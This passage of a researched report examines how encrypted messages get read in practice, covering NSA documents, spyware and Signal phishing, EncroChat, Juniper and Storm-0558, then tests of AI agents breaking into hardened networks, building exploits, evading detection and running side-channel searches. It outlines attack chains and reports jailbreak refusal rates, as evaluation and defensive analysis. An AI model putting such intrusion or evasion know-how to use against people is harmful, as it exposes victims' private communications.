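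If Adrian and colleagues are right, the NSA was breaking widely used encryption by mathematics, but only at a key length that experts had already advised people to replace. Their findings also count against Schneier's 2013 recommendation to use conventional Diffie-Hellman rather than elliptic-curve systems, whose constants he thought the NSA might have influenced. Adrian and colleagues recommended moving to elliptic curves.

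#### Limits of the archive

Journalists have published only a small part of what Snowden took. Intelligence officials asked newspapers not to publish the BULLRUN story, and the newspapers published it but left out some details, which may well include the facts that would answer this question. The NSA also kept its most sensitive methods in separate compartments, and Snowden may not have had access to all of them. The 2004 briefing, for example, mentions "hundreds of millions of dollars" spent on technology to defeat commercial encryption but does not describe the technology.

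The archive also ends in 2013. At most, the documents support the conclusion that around 2012 the NSA apparently had no general way to break AES or well-implemented PGP, but may have been able to break 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman. They don't establish what the agency can do in 2026, and they are even less informative about what an AI system could do with the same problems.

### Bulk collection and targeted access

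Encryption can be useful even against an agency that can hack almost any individual computer. Schneier points out that the NSA collected most of its internet data from the network, by tapping cables and working with telephone companies, because it could do this on a huge scale. Breaking into endpoints costs more for each target and risks discovery. If everyone encrypts their traffic, the agency has to choose whom to attack, and people it doesn't consider worth attacking keep their messages private.

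The GENIE figures support this. Even the projected 85,000 implants would have been only about one for every 32,000 internet users in 2013. An implant in a router can expose many people, so the program's reach was wider than this ratio suggests, but still far short of what a cable tap can collect from unencrypted traffic.

Encryption limits bulk collection less than this argument might suggest. Metadata remains available, and Schneier notes that the NSA collected much more of it than of content because it was easier to store and analyse. NSA rules that the *Guardian* published in June 2013 also allowed the agency to keep encrypted communications long enough to try to break them. Weakened standards reduce encryption's protection even more, because a flaw such as the one in Dual_EC_DRBG could let the agency read every connection that relied on the generator without attacking any endpoint.

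Attacking endpoints can also become cheaper. In 2011, GENIE's 1,870 staff made full use of only about one implant in eight, or between four and five machines per person. The NSA had too few people to operate the implants, and it built TURBINE to automate some of that work. Schneier's argument depends on targeted attacks remaining expensive, so it weakens as software takes over more of the operators' work.

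## Documented attacks on people and organisations that used encryption

Evidence of attacks since the Snowden files comes mostly from victims and investigators rather than the attackers' own documents. Researchers have examined infected phones and altered firmware, courts have ruled on how police obtained messages, and an official inquiry has reconstructed a major break-in. These records usually show where the attacker got the plaintext or the key, and therefore whether the encryption itself failed.

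### Zero-click spyware

Pegasus is phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Some versions arrive by a zero-click attack, in which the target doesn't have to tap or open anything. In 2019, Pegasus operators used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to target about 1,400 phones. WhatsApp encrypts messages with the Signal protocol, but the attackers didn't have to break it, because Pegasus reads messages on the phone itself. In December 2024, a US federal judge found NSO liable for the hacking.

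The company Paragon sells spyware called Graphite. In April 2025, Apple warned a small group of iPhone users that advanced spyware had targeted them. Two journalists gave their phones to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which confirmed the attacks and linked both to the same Paragon customer. The attacks exploited a flaw in how iPhones processed a photo or video shared through an iCloud link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms*.

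If Bob were the target, a similar attack would go roughly like this:

1. The operator sends Bob a message with a malicious photo or video. End-to-end encryption hides a harmful attachment from the messaging company just as it hides anything else.
2. Bob's phone decrypts the message and starts processing the picture by itself, for example to prepare a preview. Bob may be asleep.
3. The picture triggers a flaw in the software that processes it, and the phone begins to follow the attacker's instructions.
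4. Phones confine each program to its own area, so the attacker usually needs further flaws to gain control of the operating system.
5. The spyware opens Bob's stored chats with the key that the phone keeps for that purpose, and reads new messages as they arrive. It may also record from the microphone.
6. The spyware sends copies to the operator over an ordinary encrypted connection.

The operator now has Alice's message "meet at six", although her own phone is not infected and Signal's encryption worked correctly. In the Paragon case, Apple identified the flaw in step 3 and Citizen Lab found traces of the spyware. The other steps are typical of such attacks. Forensic traces rarely show which messages an operator read.

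Attackers can also infect phones through websites. *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, November 2026) describes a campaign that the French security firm Sekoia attributes to APT29, a group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group planted malicious code on legitimate websites, compromised a Ukrainian web analytics service, and copied the site of a luxury hotel near several British government buildings. It stole messages, emails and passwords from vulnerable phones. Targets had to visit one of the sites, so this was "zero-click" in a weaker sense than the Paragon attack. Sekoia says the exploits were "n-day", meaning they used already known flaws, so a fully updated phone would probably have been safe.

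### Signal accounts and linked devices

Signal users can link another device, such as a laptop, to their account by scanning a QR code with their phone. The linked device then receives its own copy of every new message. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report by Google's threat-intelligence group, describes how Russia-aligned hackers exploited this feature. They disguised the linking code as a group invitation, a security alert or part of an artillery-guidance app that Ukrainian forces use. Anyone who scanned it linked the attacker's device to their account, and Signal then correctly encrypted a copy of each new message for the attacker. One group also helped Russian soldiers link accounts on phones captured on the battlefield. No central system detects suspicious linked devices, so the victim may not notice for a long time.

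Some of these groups stole stored messages from computers they had already broken into. The Russian group Turla copied Signal's message database and configuration file, which in older versions of Signal contained the database key unencrypted.

The campaign grew in 2026. In March, *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, put the number of compromised accounts in the thousands. As well as linking devices, the attackers posed as Signal's support staff and asked for verification codes and PINs, which let them take over the whole account. Bernhard's *Signal Phishing Attack* (2026) reported that the victims included a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service.

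By June the attackers were also asking for backup recovery keys. According to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), such a key opens the account's message history and still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. Generating a new key blocks future downloads, but the attacker keeps any backup already downloaded. In November, InternetUA's *Пов’язані з ФСБ хакери атакують акаунти європейських журналістів і політиків* (2026) relayed a *Le Monde* investigation into a new wave of fake meeting invitations, some sent from the hijacked accounts of people the targets knew. At least one attack succeeded, against a person who ran a cybersecurity company.

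The FBI and CISA state that the attackers did not compromise Signal's encryption or the app. The agencies published no forensic data to support this, but it fits the attackers' behaviour, because a group that could decrypt Signal traffic would have little reason to ask people for their recovery keys.

### EncroChat

EncroChat sold phones with encrypted messaging, and organised criminals used them widely. According to 2 Hare Court (2021), a London barristers' chambers, French investigators sent an implant disguised as a system update to every EncroChat phone in the world, and it made the phones transmit their stored data. Because a single update reached every user at once, the operation is an exception to Schneier's argument that breaking into endpoints costs more per target than tapping cables.

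The English courts had to decide where the police had obtained the messages, because the law did not allow prosecutors to use messages intercepted while "being transmitted". Ross, in *EncroChat*, quotes the Court of Appeal's 2021 ruling that the implant had taken unencrypted messages from the sending phone's working memory before they left for the company's servers in Roubaix, which made the evidence admissible. In *R v Murray & Others* (2023), the Court of Appeal treated the question as settled. The 2021 ruling is unusually good evidence of where the plaintext came from, because the defendants had a strong reason to prove that the police had intercepted the messages in transit.

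The EncroChat operation had led to 6,558 arrests by June 2023, and authorities had seized or frozen close to €900 million (Eurojust, *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests*, 2023).

### Hardening phones

Black recommends that iPhone users who fear targeted surveillance turn on Lockdown Mode. Apple introduced this setting in 2022 to switch off features that spyware often exploits, including most types of message attachment. Some evidence suggests that it works. In 2023, Citizen Lab found that Lockdown Mode had warned some targets of a Pegasus attack in real time, and Citizen Lab knew of no case in which that attack had succeeded against a phone with the setting on. Apple confirmed that Lockdown Mode also blocked another Pegasus attack found that year. However, these findings cover only two attacks. Few people use Lockdown Mode, so spyware companies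 may not have tried very hard to defeat it, and researchers could have missed an attack that succeeded.

Hardware can make flaws harder to exploit. Many attacks make a program read or write the wrong part of memory. With the iPhone 17 in 2025, Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which gives each small block of memory a 4-bit tag that a program must match to use the block. An attacker who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program, so an attack that needs three correct guesses would work about once in 4,096 attempts. In an encouraging but not independent test, Apple reported that its engineers could not get earlier real-world attacks to work on the new system, even after substituting new flaws for the ones it blocked.

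Side channels can also leak memory tags, which must stay secret. TikTag, an attack published in 2024, recovered the tags in a system similar to Apple's on an Android phone in more than 95% of attempts, by exploiting how processors run instructions ahead of time. Apple designed its system to resist such leaks. Tagging also doesn't protect against mistakes in a program's logic. Apple classified the flaw in the Paragon case as a logic issue, although the attack may have needed memory errors at later stages.

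None of these defences stops a user from scanning a malicious QR code or giving away a recovery key. Checking Signal's list of linked devices is more useful against that. Installing updates promptly protects against known flaws, such as the one Apple fixed in iOS 18.3.1 after the Paragon attacks. But users have to trust whoever sends the updates, since EncroChat's users got the implant by installing one.

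### Juniper's altered constants

The attack on Juniper Networks, a maker of firewalls and VPN equipment, made encrypted traffic readable without an implant on the victim's device. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) compared dozens of versions of ScreenOS to work out what had happened.

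In 2008, Juniper had adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator that the NSA had promoted as a standard. Juniper used its own point Q and intended to pass the output through a second generator, which would have prevented the known attack. But the code for the two generators shared a loop counter. The first generator's code set the counter to 32, and the second generator ran only while it was 31 or less, so the second generator never ran. The release that introduced Dual_EC_DRBG also lengthened the random number that a firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack requires at least 26 bytes from one point on the curve, and the longer number revealed 30.

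After these changes, anyone who knew the secret number d linking P and Q could predict the firewall's keys. Nobody outside Juniper knows how it chose Q, or whether anyone knew d. In 2012 somebody broke in and replaced Q, presumably with a point for which they knew d. Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years. Testing the generator could not have revealed the change, because the output still looked random.

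Checkoway and colleagues installed their own Q on a Juniper firewall and confirmed that the attack works. They decrypted three kinds of VPN connection, using only each connection's recorded packets. In one common configuration, an attacker would also have to know or guess a shared password. There is no public proof that the intruders decrypted anyone's traffic, but it is hard to see why else they would have replaced the constant.

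The generator's security depends on an elliptic-curve problem. The intruders chose a version of the problem to which they probably already had the answer, instead of solving it. The key came from predictable random numbers and the plaintext from recorded network traffic, so better security on users' laptops would not have helped.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, read email from 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

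When a user logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a signed token confirming who they are, and the mail server checks the signature. Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's private signing keys, so it could forge tokens for other people. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Exchange Online let it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so, and that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether after replacing them manually contributed to a major outage.

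The attackers took the plaintext from Microsoft's servers, which could read the email. Encryption between the servers and their users did not protect it, because the servers treated the attackers as the users. The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it had written its own alert for unusual activity and had paid for a premium service that logged access to individual emails.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file of memory contents saved when a system fails. It later found that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024.

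The inquiry did not rule out a mathematical attack, but the group's later behaviour makes one unlikely. Microsoft publishes the public half of its signing keys, so an attacker who could calculate a private key from a public one could have done the same with the replacement. Instead, almost as soon as Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, the group turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The group had stolen authentication secrets from the security company RSA in 2011, so ordinary theft is a much better explanation.

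### What US wiretap reports show

US courts publish annual figures on wiretaps, including the number that involved encryption and the number in which investigators could not decrypt the communications. The table combines federal and state cases.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Not decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 (0.3%) | 4 of the 6 federal cases |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 (22%) | 425 (90%) |
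| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 (26%) | 533 (88%) |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 (30%) | 486 (93%) |

The encryption figures for 2015 come from The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016), which argued that officials were exaggerating the problem. That was fair at the time, but the share of wiretaps that encountered encryption has since risen nearly a hundredfold. The latest figures come from the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, and those for earlier years come from the courts' 2023 and 2024 reports. The 2025 share is probably too low because prosecutors had not supplied data for 329 of that year's wiretaps. Excluding those, 37% of wiretaps encountered encryption.

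Encryption is supposed to protect messages in transit, where wiretaps collect them, and the figures suggest that it usually does. They don't show how investigators read the other 39 encrypted wiretaps in 2025. Investigators may have exploited weak encryption, seized a phone or relied on a cooperative witness.

U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), a summary of the latest figures, explains that the wiretap reports exclude foreign-intelligence surveillance and wiretaps to which one party consented. They also don't cover data that police extract from seized phones. Investigators who expect encryption may not apply for a wiretap. This could partly explain why the total has fallen by 58% since 2015, although the courts give several other reasons for the most recent drop.

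The reports count wiretaps, not messages, so a single case may include readable phone calls as well as unreadable chats. A failure to decrypt also does not mean that the investigation failed. The wiretaps that ended in 2025 led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, but nobody has published how many of those arrests came from cases with unreadable messages.

### Why confirmed emanation attacks are rare

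Attacks on endpoints, accounts and keys are common in the public record, and some affected thousands of people. Confirmed cases of attackers recovering screen contents or keystrokes from radio emissions or sound are very rare.

| Attack | Source of the plaintext or key | Was the mathematics broken? | Publicly confirmed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus through WhatsApp | The target's phone | No | About 1,400 phones targeted |
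| Signal phishing | A linked device, stolen account or backup | No | Thousands of accounts |
| EncroChat | The phones' working memory | No | Every EncroChat phone |
| Juniper | Predictable random numbers | No, the intruders replaced a constant | Over three years of altered software, no confirmed decryption |
| Storm-0558 | A stolen key and Microsoft's servers | No sign of it | 22 organisations and 503 related accounts |
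| Screen or keyboard emanations | Radio or sound | No | RAGEMASTER listed as operational, no known target |

The best-confirmed emanation attacks, on the Egyptian and French embassies in London, were against cipher machines more than 60 years ago.

One explanation for this gap is that attackers have cheaper options. Phishing costs almost nothing, works from another country and can reach thousands of people, while someone reading a screen by radio has to get a receiver within metres of each target. Another is that such attacks are more common than they appear, because passive listening leaves no trace. If only one listening operation in a thousand became public, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 3,000 operations had come to light (0.999^3000).

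Evidence from police work supports the first explanation. Prosecutors normally have to tell a court how they obtained their evidence, so police methods tend to become public even if they leave no technical trace. US investigators had 486 wiretaps they could not read in 2025 and spent an average of $92,963 per wiretap, far more than the price of the radios used in the laboratory experiments. If reading screens by radio were a practical substitute, some of these cases should have produced evidence of its use. Police sometimes conceal sensitive methods, but doing so routinely over many years would be difficult.

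The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. The operation against the French embassy ended in 1963 and became widely known only when Wright published his memoir in 1987. If disclosure still takes 24 years, operations since about 2002 would not yet be public. Governments also still shield equipment and keep their TEMPEST limits secret, which suggests that they take the threat seriously. But the NSA planted RAGEMASTER reflectors inside video cables, which suggests that passive reception alone was often not good enough.

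Easier methods therefore probably explain most of why criminals and police rarely use emanation attacks. They explain less about well-guarded rooms whose computers have no network connection, where phishing and remote spyware are of little use. Emanation attacks could become more common if phones and accounts become much harder to break into.

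## Tests of AI systems that break into devices or analyse leaked signals

AI could make phones and accounts easier or harder to break into, because attackers use it to find flaws and defenders use it to fix them. In 2026, AI agents (models that run commands and use software tools over many steps) became able to break into a well-defended test network without human help. There is much less evidence about how well they can carry out side-channel attacks, most of which need a sensor near the target.

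### A hardened network with no planted route

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The two OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive research and has separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, runs software that looks for malicious activity, and has a dedicated workstation for its administrators. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to recover the password hash of the research network's built-in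 administrator account. This hash is the output of a one-way function applied to the password, and an intruder who has it can often log in to Windows systems without the password.

AISI gave the agents this goal and no further guidance, and had not planted a flaw for them to find. The agents formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

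GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. All 12 were on one network, Zero Energy, so they show that the model can reliably break into that network but not that it can do the same to others of similar strength.

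Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- A Windows feature that keeps login secrets in a protected part of memory was off for technical reasons. This may have mattered, since the goal was a login secret.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

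The last of these seems the most serious, because it removed a stage that AISI had meant to test. The range was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design of the range. It thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. But it does not treat the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation".

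One of AISI's earlier test ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The Decoder reports that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI found that a later version of that model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

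### Unknown flaws in real software

A simulated network runs real software, but its builders chose the layout. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use ordinary current products, including phones. Each challenge sets a goal, such as running a command on the target, and nobody knows in advance whether it is achievable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 86 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 34.

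| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and the newer one did better on hard than on medium. Irregular's difficulty predictions are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do, at least below the elite level. The failure on every elite challenge is more informative, and Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

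While attempting these challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. One let it run its own code on servers running a popular database program. Another gave it control of the part of a browser that runs code from websites. Irregular had disabled the sandbox that normally confines such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. On an up-to-date phone, GPT-6 Astra found that an app the user had already allowed to read text messages could also change or delete them.

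In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra worked with experts to find flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). Phone spyware takes the same kinds of steps. OpenAI rated the model Critical because of these results. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" if it has the right tools and access.

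Irregular and OpenAI seem to disagree about hardened targets. They may have used "hardened" to mean different things, and their tests differed: experts led the testing in which Astra escaped the browser, whereas Irregular's model worked towards a fixed goal. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that an expert using such a model without its safeguards could not break into a hardened phone. Ordinary users only have access to the model with its safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

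### From published patches to working attacks

An attacker can use a flaw that has already been patched if the target is slow to install updates. To find the flaw, the attacker compares the program before and after the patch and works out what the change prevents. The attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. The Russian-linked phone attacks that Sekoia described in November 2026 relied on flaws that were already known.

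The research group Epoch AI warns against confusing the discovery of flaws with the development of exploits, which has traditionally required rare expertise. Anthropic tested how well a model could develop exploits. It gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them by itself. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary account full control.

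Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) adds that the model could crash Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws but turned only 8 into a takeover, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. These figures probably understate what current models can do, since Anthropic described the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet for this kind of work.

Faster exploits matter because of the gap between a patch and its installation:

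time exposed = time to install the patch − time to build an exploit

If a company installs patches two weeks after release and an attacker needs ten days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for four days. If an AI model can write the exploit in six hours, the company is exposed for almost the whole two weeks. Installing the patch within 12 hours would cut the exposure to six hours. The NCSC now asks for internet-facing systems to be patched within hours, but many companies can't do this because they have to test each patch first and may have to shut systems down to install it. Attackers also have to find targets and deliver the exploit, so the actual exposure is somewhat shorter than in these examples.

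### AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The attackers targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

A year later, on 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use programs written to help companies test their own security, and run them with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

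According to the NCSC, the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. In the simplest kind of endpoint attack, for example, an agent can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models that reached real systems during safety tests in the summer of 2026 also mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

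In the laboratory tests, models discovered new flaws and built their own tools, while the criminals' agents mostly tried known methods very quickly. One reason for the difference is that criminals often use weaker models. Open models are four to six months behind the best ones, and the NCSC expects that in 2027 they will match the abilities seen in Zero Energy. Another reason is that attackers have little need for new flaws while so many old ones remain unfixed. The NCSC's evidence also comes only from detected attacks, and novel attacks may be harder to detect.

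#### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems after running for less than 12 hours. They got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The information they reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on a *Washington Post* report.

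Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited information in its IT, sales and human-resources systems. The information included some customers' contact and account details (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic said that users' conversations with Claude, its source code and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were not exposed. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications.

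The two companies agree that the agents got in and roughly agree on what they read, so this is good evidence that agents can break into a technically skilled company. It is weaker evidence that agents can reach the company's best-protected secrets, because they may not have tried to reach the model weights, or may have tried and failed. Cathedral also had an interest in making its product look effective, and the public accounts don't make clear how much its staff helped.

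Encryption offered little protection here because a business program has to decrypt messages and salary records to display or search them. An intruder who controls the program or its access rights can therefore read them too. Storm-0558 was able to read email from Microsoft's servers for a similar reason. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was an enormous problem for everyone.

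### Staying unnoticed

Most of these tests measure whether an agent gains access. But someone who wants to read a person's encrypted messages usually has to keep that access for weeks or months as the messages arrive, and an implant soon stops being useful once the target discovers it.

Current agents seem to be much weaker at avoiding detection. The NCSC describes their attacks as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%, while success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so it doesn't show whether a model could have avoided them.

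Stealth matters less to an attacker who needs only one secret, because downloading a message history or a backup key may take minutes and the victim can't undo it. It also matters less because most people have no security team to watch their phone. Citizen Lab confirmed the Paragon infections only after Apple had warned the owners.

### AI in side-channel research

Neural networks have already been used to recover screen contents from radio emissions, keystrokes from sound and secret keys from a chip's power use, but each network is trained for a single task, such as matching a spectrogram to a letter. In the experiments, human researchers chose the target, set up the antenna or microphone, collected the training data and worked out why early versions failed. A general-purpose AI agent would be useful for those steps.

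AgentSCA, which Yaman introduced in 2023, seems to have been the first system of this kind. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a language model reads a description of the hardware and writes a script to measure it. The model then runs statistical tests on the measurements and revises the script, repeating the cycle until it has a complete attack that is ready to run. The survey concludes that such agents reduce the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. This is plausible, but AgentSCA, which used a language model from 2023, shows only that the method works in principle.

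*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) goes a step further with SCAgent, which searches for unknown side channels. The user names an event to detect and supplies the system's documentation. SCAgent then works in a loop:

1. One component proposes a batch of measurements that might reveal the event.
2. A second component checks whether the measurements really differ enough when the event happens.
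3. The results of the check guide the next batch, and successful channels go into a database.

The second step matters because a language model can easily produce a convincing explanation of why some measurement should leak information, and the check rejects that explanation if the leak doesn't appear in the data. Side channels also suit AI agents because the check lets a computer score each attempt without a human judge. Models have improved fastest at tasks that can be scored this way.

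Finding leaks in code is probably the easiest part to automate. An agent can compile a program, look for branches that depend on the key, run it thousands of times with different keys and compare the timings on its own computer. This would catch leaky branches that a compiler has added. An agent could also find the leading-zeros optimisation that made the attack in *Lend Me Your Ear* possible.

Better analysis can reduce the number of measurements an attack needs, but it can't recover information that the measurements don't contain. The limits that Béguinot and colleagues derived for masked chips therefore apply to AI agents too.

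#### Collecting the signal

An agent running in a data centre can't pick up a monitor's radio emissions or attach a probe to a smart card. Someone has to place a sensor near the target, or the agent has to take over a device that is already there and has a suitable sensor. Only a few side channels avoid this requirement:

| Secret | Sensor or position | Could an agent get it remotely? |
|---|---|---|
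| Picture on a screen | Antenna, usually within metres | Only through a compromised radio receiver nearby |
| Typed text | Microphone in the room or on a call | Yes, through a hacked phone or laptop, or by joining a call |
| Key in a smart card | Probe on the power line | No |
| Key in a server with variable timing | Any network connection | Yes, if the differences are large enough |
| Topic of an encrypted chat | Position on the network path | Yes, through a hacked router |

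Microphones are the most useful of these because almost every phone and laptop has one. An agent that has taken over Alice's phone can already read her Signal messages, so it would gain nothing by listening to her type them. The microphone would help it learn secrets that never reach the phone, such as the master password she types on her laptop or a document that a colleague writes at the next desk. Ordinary phones can't tune to the frequencies that leak a screen's picture, so that attack will still need special equipment in the right place.

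These attacks also require training data from physical devices. Dubrova and colleagues trained their network on 150,000 traces from a test board, and Maurya needed recordings from dozens of keyboards. An agent can write the software, but somebody has to buy the devices and connect them. A well-funded organisation could automate a laboratory with many devices, but a criminal with only a rented model could not.

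### Patches, proofs and leakage tests

The clearest gain for defenders so far is in finding and fixing flaws. In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Many kernel flaws are minor or hard to exploit, so these probably don't amount to a thousand ways into a computer. But the number suggests that AI is finding flaws that people had missed for years.

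Patching should be particularly effective against attacks that chain several flaws together, as phone spyware usually does. Suppose a spyware company holds a chain of three flaws, and Apple finds and fixes half of all the flaws in its phones. If each flaw is equally likely to be fixed, the chain survives only if Apple misses all three, a probability of 0.5^3, or 12.5%. Attackers can look for replacements with the same AI tools, but two similar models will often find the same flaws, which helps the defender if it searches first.

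In formal verification, a developer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and a computer checks the proof. This could in principle remove whole classes of flaws. Such proofs take experts a great deal of time, so AI could help a lot by writing them. But a proof covers only the property the developer chose to state. For example, an RSA program that uses square-and-multiply can be proved to give the correct output even though it leaks the key. To rule out the leak, the developer has to state and prove a property about running time or about each intermediate value, as researchers already do for masking.

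Developers can also use tools like SCAgent to look for leaks before release. They have an advantage over attackers because they own the chip, know its design and can record as many traces as they like. But a leak in hardware is much harder to fix after the sale. A software update can add blinding or constant-time code, but it can't shield a cable in a laptop that has already been sold.

### Which side has gained more so far

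David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, and that AI-enabled attacks would therefore probably grow. Mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers, which supports his view. An attacker's agent that crashes a program or tries a wrong password can move to the next target, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system may stop the hospital from working. A person therefore usually has to approve what a defender's agent does.

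In September, and again in early November, British officials said that the surge in newly found flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation, but three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements are compatible because the attacks in the later report used familiar weaknesses rather than the newly found ones, and because incident reports take time to reach the agency. Neither statement included a count that would let anyone compare the damage AI has done with the damage it has prevented.

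On this evidence, AI has probably helped attackers more against organisations that patch slowly or have lost track of their systems and keys than against people with recent phones that update automatically. Those people may well be safer than before from attacks on known flaws, because makers find more flaws and the phones install the fixes within days. This added safety doesn't extend to attacks by someone with a strong unreleased model and a particular target, who could search for a new chain of flaws in that target's phone. Judging by the Zero Energy runs, the search might cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, though nobody has published a test of exactly this. AI agents could also replace the human operators whose shortage limited the NSA's GENIE programme.

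## AI results against the mathematics of encryption

AI systems can also attack encryption directly. In 2026 they helped find weaknesses in several methods, and in December the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. As of 5 December, nobody had published an attack that can read properly encrypted modern traffic.

### What "unbreakable" means

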